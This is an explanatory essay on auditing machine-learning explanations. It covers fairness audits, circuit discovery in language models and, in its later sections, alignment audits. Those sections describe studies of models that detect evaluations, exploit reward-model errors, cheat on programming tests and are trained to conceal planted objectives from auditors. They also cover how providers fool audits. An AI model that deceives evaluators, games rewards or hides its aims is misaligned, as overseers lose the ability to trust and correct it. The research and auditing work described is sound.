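Suppose a group of refused borrowers pool their letters to check whether the lender's explanations are true. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many cases they would need. The paper treats a local explanation as a simple rule that is supposed to hold in a region around one applicant, such as "applicants much like you are refused if their debts exceed $20,000". The only way to check the rule is to find other applicants in the region and see whether it predicts the lender's decisions about them.

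Let λ be the share of applicants in the smallest such region. The theorem shows that the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With too few cases, any checking method will misjudge some lender's explanations at least a third of the time. If a region contains one applicant in 10,000, the borrowers need about 10,000 records to find even one other person in it.

With many features, the regions can be far smaller. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three nested spheres in d dimensions. For these data, a linear rule for a point on the outer sphere either fails for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, which is less than one case in a billion when d = 20.

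An auditor who can query the model can avoid this limit by creating cases inside the region, though these cases may be artificial. SHAP specifies neither a region nor a rule, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Even a rule that passes the check may mislead in other ways.

Under query access, a provider that can tell which queries come from the auditor can also alter its answers to hide a gap between two groups' approval rates. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study an auditor that compares the answers with what a plausible model would give. If the provider knows the auditor's standard of plausibility, it can choose answers that are both plausible and fair whenever such answers exist. A standard based on a public test dataset therefore offers no protection, because the provider can see the dataset too.

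A private one can help. Suppose the auditor has repayment records for 500 people in each of two groups, and 60% of one group repaid but only 40% of the other. To approve both groups at the same rate, the provider's answers must contradict at least 100 of the 1,000 records. The auditor will notice this if good models are wrong about 5% of the time, but not if they are wrong about 20% of the time. The theorem gives the probability of detection in terms of the distance δ between the records and the nearest fair set of answers, and the largest error τ that the auditor will accept. As δ rises from zero to τ, the probability rises from 0 to 1. (This assumes that all models within the accepted error are equally likely.)

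In experiments on employment records and photographs of celebrities, providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. When Garcia Bourrée and colleagues increased the auditor's sample from 100 cases to 5,000, the gap a provider could hide shrank to zero for one easy task, recognising smiles, but not in the other three settings they plotted.

A provider may also answer honestly and change the model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, assume that the new model must repeat the old answers on the B cases the auditor inspected and can do anything elsewhere. Let N be the number of people whose decisions the provider could reverse to widen the gap in approval rates, and let s be the size of the larger group. However well the auditor chooses the cases, the provider can widen the gap by at least

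(N − B) / s

Suppose there are 10,000 applicants in two equal groups, with approval rates of 60% and 58%. The provider can widen the gap by approving the 2,000 refused applicants in the favoured group and refusing the 2,900 approved applicants in the other, so N is 4,900. If the auditor inspects 1,000 cases, the gap can still grow by 3,900/5,000, or 78 percentage points.

That calculation assumes the auditor inspects only the most useful cases. A second theorem requires the gap in the audited sample to be within a tolerance α of the model's true gap. If the sample also has equal numbers from each group, the B in the formula becomes B(1 + t)/2, where t is the true gap plus α. When α is 3 points, the 1,000 inspected cases block only 525 changes, and the gap can grow by 87.5 points.

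A real lender would lose money by approving everyone in one group and refusing almost everyone in the other. When Verma and colleagues restricted the provider to logistic regressions or neural networks, the increases were consistently smaller than the bounds. The theorems mainly show that a certificate based on a sample of answers guarantees little about a model that the provider can still replace.

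### Committing to one model

The provider should commit to a model before the audit begins. It can do this by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights. The string doesn't reveal the weights, and the provider can't later find different weights that match it.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes an attack on certification schemes. The attack fails if the auditor draws the test data after the provider has committed to a model, and independently of that model. Otherwise, the provider could fit the model to the test.

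Committing to a model does not limit the search that came before it, so a lender can train 60 models, explain them all and commit to the most flattering one. To support a claim about how it trained the model, the lender would also have to commit to its code, data and selection rule before training, so that the auditor could repeat the procedure. Sharma and colleagues suggest something similar for researchers, who could register their analysis plans in advance if the plans covered every model and setting the software might try.

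### Letting the auditor choose the settings

The auditor should next choose the test data, baseline, explainer and number of runs. This prevents all three strategies that Goethals and colleagues describe. As in any audit, the auditor should fix these choices before seeing any scores.

Publishing the audit choices early lets other analysts reproduce the audit but also lets the provider prepare for it. One compromise is to publish the explainer and the rule for choosing a baseline, but keep the test cases and random seeds secret until the provider has committed to a model. The provider can still prepare for a known explainer by building a model that treats the explainer's artificial inputs differently from real ones.

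### Proving that the explanation is genuine

Many providers won't let outsiders see their models. A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs, in this case the model's weights. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, use such proofs for LIME, in direct response to Bordt and colleagues:

1. The provider commits to its model and to a secret random number. The settings for LIME are either public or part of the commitment.
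2. An applicant submits their data and another random number.
3. The provider combines the two numbers to generate LIME's altered copies, so neither side controls the randomness.
4. The provider returns the decision, the explanation and a proof that both come from the committed model.
5. The applicant checks the proof.

To save computation, the proof only verifies that the provider's linear formula is close enough to the best one, instead of repeating LIME's search for it.

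With 300 altered copies, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. But the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units, and much larger models would need far more computation. At the average of 1.17 minutes for one version of LIME, proving 10,000 explanations one after another would take about eight days. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) notes that cryptographic audits also typically need the provider's active cooperation.

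The proof prevents the provider from swapping models, changing the settings or rerunning LIME until the result looks good. It doesn't show that the explanation is informative, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can train a biased model whose explanations look harmless. They suggest adding a proof of how the provider trained the model, but that wouldn't reveal how many other models the provider trained and discarded. The provider could also use a different model for applicants who don't receive a proof, so every decision would need one.

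### Repeating the audit after each update

A commitment covers one set of weights, so each retrained model needs a new commitment and a new audit. The auditor can keep the same explainer and baseline rule to make the results comparable. The test cases should be new, because the provider may have learned from the old ones. Checking that the old explanation still fits isn't enough, since the fairwashed surrogates often fitted new models too.

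Repeated audits also give a dishonest provider more chances to pass. If an unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing each audit, a provider that submits 14 such models has about a 51% chance that at least one passes, assuming the results are independent. The auditor should record every submission, including failures, and make the test stricter after each submission. For a lender that retrains quarterly, the cost of four full audits a year may be a reason to update the model less often.

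## Explaining a language model by its internal circuits

An attribution for a lender's model divides the output among inputs such as income and postcode. A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words in a prompt, and an auditor who knows which words mattered may still not know how the model used them. Some researchers therefore attribute the output to the model's internal parts instead, looking for a circuit, a subset of the internal connections said to produce a given behaviour. Explanations can compete even within a single frozen model, not just across equally accurate models, because many of its circuits may pass the same tests.

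### How researchers find a circuit

Much of this work uses GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between words, and one MLP block, which processes the information at each word. Each part adds its output to a running sum that every later part takes as input, so each part is connected to all the later ones. The model has 32,491 connections, counting the three inputs of each attention head separately.

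In the standard exercise, the prompt says that Mary and John went to the store and ends "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right continuation is "Mary". Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe a procedure that goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a measure of the behaviour, here the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".
2. Write a corrupted prompt that removes the reason for the answer. If "Sally" replaces the second "John", Mary and John become about equally likely.
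3. Run the model on both prompts and record what each connection carries.
4. Estimate how much the measure would change if one connection carried its corrupted value.
5. Keep the connections with the largest estimated effects, ideally only 1–2% of them.
6. Run the model on the original prompt again, with corrupted values on every connection outside the circuit.

The circuit is faithful if the measure hardly changes in the last step. Suppose "Mary" leads by 3.5 points on the original prompt and by 0 on the corrupted one. If the lead is still 3.0 when only the circuit is intact, the circuit recovers 3.0/3.5, or 86%, of the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 85%.

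Measuring the effects in step 4 exactly would take a separate run for each connection. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate them all from two runs and one calculation of gradients:

effect of a connection ≈ (corrupted value − original value) × gradient of the measure

Suppose a connection carries 2 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the measure rises by 0.4 per unit. The estimated effect is then (0.5 − 2) × 0.4 = −0.6. A real connection carries hundreds of numbers, and the method adds up the products. The estimates are rough, and on a task about documenting Python functions they explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects. But over three tasks, the resulting circuits matched circuits worked out by hand more closely than those from slower automated methods did.

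Hanna and colleagues note that this formula is "essentially identical" to one for attributing an output to input words. The corrupted prompt is the baseline, and the connections take the place of the features. The formula therefore has the same weaknesses inside the model. A connection that carries the same value on both prompts scores zero even if the model depends on it heavily, just as postcode does when the baseline has the applicant's own postcode. The gradient can also be zero where a larger change would matter, as it was for the income of the $90,000 earner. To solve this second problem, Hanna and colleagues use the method of integrated gradients, averaging the gradient over five steps between the two prompts. This made the circuits more faithful on many tasks.

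Other explainers have internal counterparts too. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists a version of the Shapley value for neurons and a method that fits a linear formula as LIME does, but to a model's parts.

Unlike ordinary attribution, circuit discovery ends with a direct test. But corrupting 98% of a model's connections puts it in a state it never reaches in normal use, so the test has some of the same weaknesses as tests that use off-data inputs.

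### Small networks with many perfect explanations

Passing the test would identify the model's mechanism if only one circuit could pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to list every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

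Researchers can explain such a network in two ways. They can find a circuit and then work out what its neurons compute, or they can propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. For XOR, the algorithm might be "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a". To test an algorithm, researchers change one of its intermediate results, make the matching change in the network, and check that both give the same output. Each approach has two stages, and the team found several perfect answers at all four:

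| Stage | Standard for a perfect answer | Number found in the XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit | It gives every output correctly on its own | 85 |
| Interpret its neurons | Logic gates fit all the neurons' activations | 536 per circuit, on average |
| Find an algorithm | Matching changes always have the same effect | 2, out of 2 tested |
| Locate it in the network | Matching changes always have the same effect | 159 places for the two algorithms |

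The first approach alone therefore gave 45,543 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons. Some of the 85 circuits may be smaller ones with a harmless neuron added, so the count probably overstates how many explanations really differ. The two algorithms are harder to dismiss as versions of the same explanation, because they describe different steps.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median count for the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. The team trained another network, with layers of 128 neurons, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, and any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue through each of them.

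Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that networks this simple differ greatly from language models. They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. An engineer can use any explanation that helps predict or control a network, but an auditor who has to state how the model reached its decision is less free to choose among incompatible explanations.

### How often two analysts would make the same claim

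Mahale measured how much this freedom affects a written claim about a real language model, of the kind a provider might file under the EU's documentation rules. The study used GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John task, and varied seven choices that an analyst has to make:

- the discovery method (seven options, of which one crashed every time)
- how to replace the values on removed connections (seven)
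- the kind of corrupted prompt (four, relevant to five of the seven replacement methods)
- the metric for judging a circuit (four)
- the threshold a circuit has to meet (three)
- the wording of the prompts (two)
- the random seed that selects the prompts (five)

Every option came from published software, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run. The replacement methods and corrupted prompts combine in 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 ways. Combining these with the six working discovery methods and the other options gives 6 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 15,840 specifications. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a claim about whether the circuit lay mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed.

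The flip rate F is the probability that two specifications picked at random lead to different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

N is the number of specifications, n is the number that lead to a particular claim, and the sum runs over all the claims. Suppose that of ten analysts, five reach one claim, three reach a second and two reach a third. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of analysts, and 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 of them agree. The flip rate is 1 − 28/90 = 0.69.

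Mahale's 7,561 specifications disagreed slightly more often:

| Pairs compared | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Pairs with the same metric | 59.4% |
| Pairs with the same circuit size, for a claim that names only the layers | 27.1% |

Mahale proposes that a provider should file a claim only if at least 80% of defensible specifications lead to it, or 90% or 95% under a stricter rule. Only 41% of specifications led to the most common claim, "early layers, distributed", and 28% led to the next most common, "late layers, sparse".

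These two claims contradict each other as written, but they may come from similar rankings of the connections. Analysts kept between 10 and 10,000 connections. If the top 10 connections are in late layers and most of the next several thousand are in early ones, an analyst who keeps 10 will report late layers and one who keeps 10,000 will report early layers. Fixing the size of the circuit reduced the flip rate more than fixing any of the seven choices.

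The 27.1% is an average over circuit sizes that gave very different results. Claims from circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections never differed, but this agreement shows little, because randomly chosen connections also always gave a single claim at those sizes. From 10 to 2,000 connections, the full claim differed in 34–58% of pairs. An auditor is more likely to want a circuit in this range, since nobody can read one with 10,000 connections.

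The circuits were still more consistent than random ones. At equal size, the full claim differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random selections of connections. For circuits with 50 connections, the figures were 46% and 73%. Discovery methods therefore find something in the model, but not consistently enough to meet Mahale's standard.

Fixing the random seed reduced the flip rate by only 0.1 points. The sample of prompts may still matter, because the other six choices varied and could produce nearly as much disagreement by themselves. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a connection's exact effect varies widely from one prompt to the next, and that small changes in the data or settings lead to very different circuits. They recommend repeating the discovery on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits vary.

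Mahale's figures come from one small model and one task. A replication on Pythia-160m, a model of similar size, was planned but had not been run when the study appeared in August 2026. The surviving specifications also favor one way of judging circuits. Of the 3,960 specifications that judged a circuit by how much its removal hurts the model, 3,947 produced one, compared with only 877 of those that judged a circuit by how well it works alone. More than half of the claims therefore describe circuits that never had to do the task alone.

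### Different circuits that do the same work

Disagreement between circuits would matter less if they were interchangeable versions of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy from earlier in the prompt, so if a prompt contains A B C D and later repeats A B C, the answer is D. The team kept this task fixed and varied how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixture. They extracted circuits three times for each of these five word sets in every model, which gave 75 circuits.

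The circuits differed, slightly more between bands than within a band, but several tests suggested that the models handled rare and common words similarly. Adding the connections found in only one band's circuits to those common to all the circuits improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on that band. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the full circuit's performance. To confirm that the tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small models to follow two rules that used different internal parts, and the tests distinguished the two rules.

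The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were right on 92% of prompts with more common words, but circuits found with more common words were right on only 72% of prompts with rarer ones. Makou and colleagues think this is because the rare-word circuits were larger.

They also show that a common way of testing circuits is too lenient because it keeps every outgoing connection of any part in the circuit, instead of only the connections in the circuit. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so an auditor should test exactly the connections the provider names.

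Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits were not interchangeable. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, about the rate expected from unrelated circuits with the same accuracy. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. But the smallest circuits were right only about 51% of the time, which is close to guessing if the test was a choice between the two names, so comparing them can't show whether the accurate circuits share a mechanism. The most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts, so their low kappa means only that their few mistakes fell on different prompts.

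The two studies are therefore compatible. Makou and colleagues used one discovery method, and all their circuits, except those in the smallest model, recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy on the words used to find them. Their result supports a claim about what a model computes, such as "it finds the earlier sequence and copies the next word", but not a claim about where the computation happens, because interchangeable circuits can lie in different layers.

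An auditor who wants two very different circuits can search for them. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-2 by penalising connections that an earlier search had chosen. For the Mary-and-John task, they found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Both always produced the right answer, even with every other connection set to zero, yet they shared only 96 connections, 4.1% of those in either circuit. In twenty searches that differed only in their random starting points, the circuits had just 20 connections in common out of 6,560.

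Chen and colleagues conclude that the model supports the task through several distinct mechanisms at once. But their results suggest that the few connections the circuits share account for much of the accuracy. Eleven connections common to many of their circuits were enough for more than 90% accuracy, and three were enough for 87%. When they removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, although nearly all of the second circuit remained. Either the second circuit depends on the 96 shared connections, or it works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

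They reply that none of the three connections is essential. Removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, although removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When the search could not use any of the three, it found no good circuit for the whole task, but it did find good ones after they split the task in two by the order of the names. Whether the three connections count as the core of the mechanism therefore depends on how the analyst defines the task.

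A circuit can be faithful without being specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. The circuits that two discovery methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that one of those methods found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method could therefore matter more than the task. With that same method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. An auditor who removes a circuit and sees a behaviour disappear should therefore check that other behaviours survive.

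Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, but they varied between examples. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

One remedy is to report only the connections that recur across analysis settings. *CIRCUS* (2026) repeats circuit discovery under many settings, counts how often each connection appears, and sorts the connections into core, contingent and noise. The core resembles the partial order of features on which all good models agree. The counts still depend on which settings the analyst includes, and the experiments covered only short factual prompts and models with 1–2 billion parameters.

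### Neuron groups in larger models

Some circuit explanations consist only of a group of neurons, without the connections between them. In 2026 the company Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons did not. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary and whether others could do the same job.

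Yavuz couldn't fit the 32-billion-parameter model into memory, so he used three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, still about ten times the size of GPT-2 small. The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the activations they had on the simpler question of who the main character is. The intermediate answer then scored higher than the correct one in 28 of 32 cases, which never happened with 12 random neurons.

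Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. For the *Lion King* question, it had four, seven or eight, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

Such alternatives were less common for confident answers. Yavuz measured confidence by the correct answer's lead over the intermediate one and divided the cases at 4 points, where the model rates the correct answer about 55 times as likely:

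| Lead of the correct answer | Cases with two separate subsets that each changed the answer |
|---|---|
| Under 4 points | 13 of 15 |
| 4 points or more | 4 of 13 |

This may be largely arithmetic, because the neurons' effects roughly added up. A group that can shift the scores by 6 points may contain two separate subsets that each overcome a lead of 2.5 points, but probably not two that each overcome a lead of 3.5. A larger group might contain two such subsets for the confident answers too. Yavuz also chose the cut-off after seeing the results for one model and calls the finding exploratory.

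The groups worked on rephrasings of the same question but had little effect on other questions. They reduced the correct answer's lead by 152–189% on their own question and by 9–18% on others. A reduction above 100% changes the answer. Part of the change came from disruption rather than anything specific to Simba, because giving the neurons their activations from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the lead by 85–92%.

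An experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, shows how easily an auditor could misread the role of a group of neurons. The model had to choose between two capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, and the effect was almost as large on new questions. Zeroing random neurons had no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried any information about Paris, even though the model's answer about that city depended on them.

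## Looking for misaligned reasons in a language model

The circuit studies began with a behaviour that the analysts had already seen, such as completing a sentence with "Mary". An alignment audit investigates whether a seemingly well-behaved model has hidden aims or behaviours, and it often begins without an observed example. Suppose one language model gives balanced policy advice about every country, while another gives the same advice in every tested conversation but favours one government in other conversations. These two models are like the twin models, with conversations in place of loan applicants. The auditor wants to support a reason claim, namely that the model behaves well for reasons that will still apply in untested situations.

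### What passing every test can establish

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this problem into a theorem. It makes three assumptions:

- The auditor observes behaviour only in a finite set of possible conversations.
- A model's behaviour may depend on signs that it is being tested, such as the format of the prompt.
- Two models exist that behave identically in all those conversations and differently in others.

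By the theorem, no test confined to those conversations can distinguish the two models. The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of the auditor's messages and the model's replies. Both models give each reply with the same probability, so each possible test result is as likely with one model as with the other.

This result follows almost entirely from the third assumption. The second isn't needed, since models A and B pass the same tests without detecting anything. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional and says it doesn't make behavioural tests uninformative. How much it matters in practice depends on whether training produces such pairs of models and on how far the tests differ from real use.

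In a simulation from the same paper, two agents failed at nearly the same rate in testing but at very different rates in real use. The agents cross a grid with deadly lava tiles. Blue guardrails always mark the bridge in the test layouts, but they are there only half the time in real use. One agent is careful to avoid the lava whether or not the guardrails are there, and the other takes a risky shortcut whenever they are missing. Over 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In real use, those rates were 0.024% and 48.4%.

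The paper also derives a limit on such differences. Let V be the largest difference between testing and use in the probability of any action, and let I be the information that the model's surroundings carry about which of the two it is in (in nats, the natural-logarithm unit). Then

V ≤ √(2I)

In the simulation, I is about 0.22, so V can't exceed 66 percentage points. The agent sees something different in only half the layouts, which gives a tighter limit of 50. The more closely the tests resemble real use, the less a model's average behaviour can differ between them, but this resemblance doesn't make rare behaviour easier to catch. A model that misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, in both tests and real use, has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests.

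Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output one label when the prompt announced an evaluation and another when it announced deployment. The model was right every time on new questions, but when the announcements were reworded, it chose the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases and gave neither label in two thirds of cases. The experiment shows that someone can train such a switch on purpose, but not that ordinary training produces one.

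### Four teams and a planted objective

Researchers can practise alignment audits on models whose hidden aim they planted themselves. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such an exercise. Developers train chatbots partly by rewarding replies that get high scores from a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings. Anthropic invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. The company then taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models really make these errors, and trained it to exploit 47 of them.

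The trained model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit. Since nothing else linked the 52 behaviours, Anthropic concluded that the model's objective was to get high scores from reward models. This is unusually good evidence for a claim about a model's reasons, because the supposed reason correctly predicted behaviour in new situations. Anthropic also trained the model never to admit why it behaved this way.

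Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. They had different levels of access to the model and to a sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause.

Three of the four teams succeeded. They chatted with the model, asked it to rate its own personality (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy), and wrote the beginnings of answers for it to continue. Some used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal activity in terms of features, many of which people can label. Each successful team made its breakthrough by finding the few training documents about reward-model errors. The fourth team had no access to the data. Results from only four teams aren't strong evidence about which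 kind of access matters most, and real training data may contain no documents that fully explain a model's behavior.

On the fastest team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes using the autoencoder. The team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features it activated. One of these features was also strongly active on the documents about reward-model errors. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text with a similar meaning to the sentence worked equally well, so the result is weaker evidence than it first seemed that the autoencoder extracted hidden knowledge from the model.

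The autoencoder did better in another test. When the model added chocolate to an omelette recipe, searching the data for similar text found only more recipes, but the autoencoder's active features included some about reward-model errors. Switching those features on and off confirmed they caused the model to add the chocolate. Anthropic still concluded that the exercise doesn't show whether such tools help in real audits.

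### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Human teams are hard to recruit and can't investigate the same model twice without already knowing the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an automated investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattery, appear in nearly every conversation. Others appear only in a particular context, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising everything that an Anthropic researcher writes.

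Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on example conversations and by training on fictional documents that describe the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. This second stage was needed because many of the models confessed. The researchers report that the models trained on documents did so in about 51% of their answers to test prompts, and that the stronger method reduced this to about 2%.

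The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. That makes 896 runs per set of tools:

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
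| Continuing a given start of an answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool asks the model to continue plain text instead of answering as an assistant. It succeeded in 83–87% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because continuing text resembles their training. Its overall average implies a success rate of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, which had conversation training and the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat.

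Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average. On one model that argues against AI regulation, they raised the number of successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. Their active features pointed to AI governance, which prompted the agent to ask about policy. But two of the helper-model tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model. This model was one of the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools, so the improvement may be larger than an auditor would get on an unfamiliar model.

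The success rates measure only sensitivity, because every model had a planted behaviour. The benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless one. An auditor who submits ten suspicions about a real model also has to find out which, if any, are true.

### Why good evidence may not help the investigator

A tool can give an agent accurate evidence without improving the agent's verdict. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and attribute it to how the agent worked.

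The agent sometimes hardly used a tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When a helper model wrote many varied prompts, text completion became the best technique in the comparison.

Other tools distracted the agent. In one set-up, it could read summaries of conversations that another auditing program, Petri, had already held with the model. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents spent their questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to most of the planted behaviours. The success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. Steering the model towards honesty had a similar effect, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

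The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the answer, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. In another case, the summaries described a model whose enthusiasm grew during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

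More capable agents may use the tools better, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect. Until they do, showing that a tool's output contains the answer isn't enough to justify using it. An auditor can measure the tool's value by comparing verdicts reached with and without it, as Guo and colleagues recommend for explanations in general.

These results also provide little evidence about attribution in the strict sense. The autoencoder tool listed which features were active, not how much each contributed to an output, and a feature can be active without affecting the output. The prompting tools test behaviour directly. Some developers try attribution in their audits. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports experimenting with attribution graphs, which trace how internal features contribute to an output, alongside autoencoder features.

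### Attributing a bad answer to internal features

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a method developed at OpenAI that does measure contributions. They call the features of a sparse autoencoder "latents", which helps to distinguish them from input features such as income. Their autoencoders typically have about 2 million latents. The method works like this:

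1. Choose prompts to which the model sometimes responds badly and sometimes well, and collect a bad and a good completion for each.
2. For every latent, estimate how much it contributed to the bad completion.
3. Do the same for the good completion, and subtract.
4. Average the differences over all the pairs.
5. Keep the 100 latents with the largest averages.
6. Test each of these by steering, which means artificially strengthening or weakening the latent while the model writes new completions.

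Step 2 uses the loss L, which is higher when the model finds a completion less likely. At each token of the prompt, the score of a latent is

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the model's internal activity at that token, ā is its average over many other prompts, d is the direction that represents the latent, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a. The formula estimates how much resetting the latent to its average would increase the loss. Syed and colleagues used the same formula for connections, but with the corrupted value where this one has the average activity.

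Suppose a latent has the value 3 at some token, its average is 1, and the loss on the bad completion falls by 0.2 for each unit the latent rises. The score is −(−0.2) × (3 − 1) = 0.4, so resetting the latent to its average would make the bad completion about a third less likely. If the loss on the good completion rises by 0.1 per unit, the score for that completion is −0.2 and the difference between the two scores is 0.6. Subtracting removes much of the effect of what the two completions share, such as their topic.

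One attribution calculation scores all the latents, as it did for connections, whereas steering requires many new completions for each latent and another model to grade them. Attribution therefore narrows the latents to a shortlist, and steering tests those without relying on the attribution formula. If the formula misses an important latent, steering never tests that latent.

### Two kinds of misbehaviour and one latent

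The first case study used a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, which had also begun to misbehave on unrelated topics. The method used 35 pairs of completions to produce a shortlist of latents, and the top ones were associated with words such as "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent". Weakening many of the latents made this model misbehave less, and strengthening many of them made a separate, well-behaved model misbehave. GPT-5 graded the results.

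The second case study used 148 pairs of completions and a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. Again, many of the 100 latents could steer a model towards or away from the behaviour.

In both cases, Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the shortlist with 100 latents chosen more simply, by how much their activity differed between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one. The attribution shortlist contained more latents that changed behaviour when steered, and their average effect was larger. This supports the distinction between being active and contributing. The simpler method also needs a second, closely related model, which an auditor may not have.

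The same latent ranked first in both studies, and strengthening it had a larger effect than strengthening any other latent tested. Doing so increased misaligned answers by 53% in one study and undesirable endorsements by 40% in the other. The first figure must be in percentage points, because the model had shown no misaligned behaviour before steering. The latent is most active on heated political writing, and strengthening it produces aggressive and extreme text, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

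Impressively, the highest of roughly 2 million scores belonged to the latent with the strongest measured effect, but this falls well short of identifying the model's reason for misbehaving. Making almost any model more provocative would probably lead a grader to rate its answers as worse. Strengthening a latent in a well-behaved model shows that it can cause misbehaviour there. Weakening it in the misbehaving model gives better evidence that it contributed to the original answers, but still doesn't show whether the model has an aim that the provocative answers serve.

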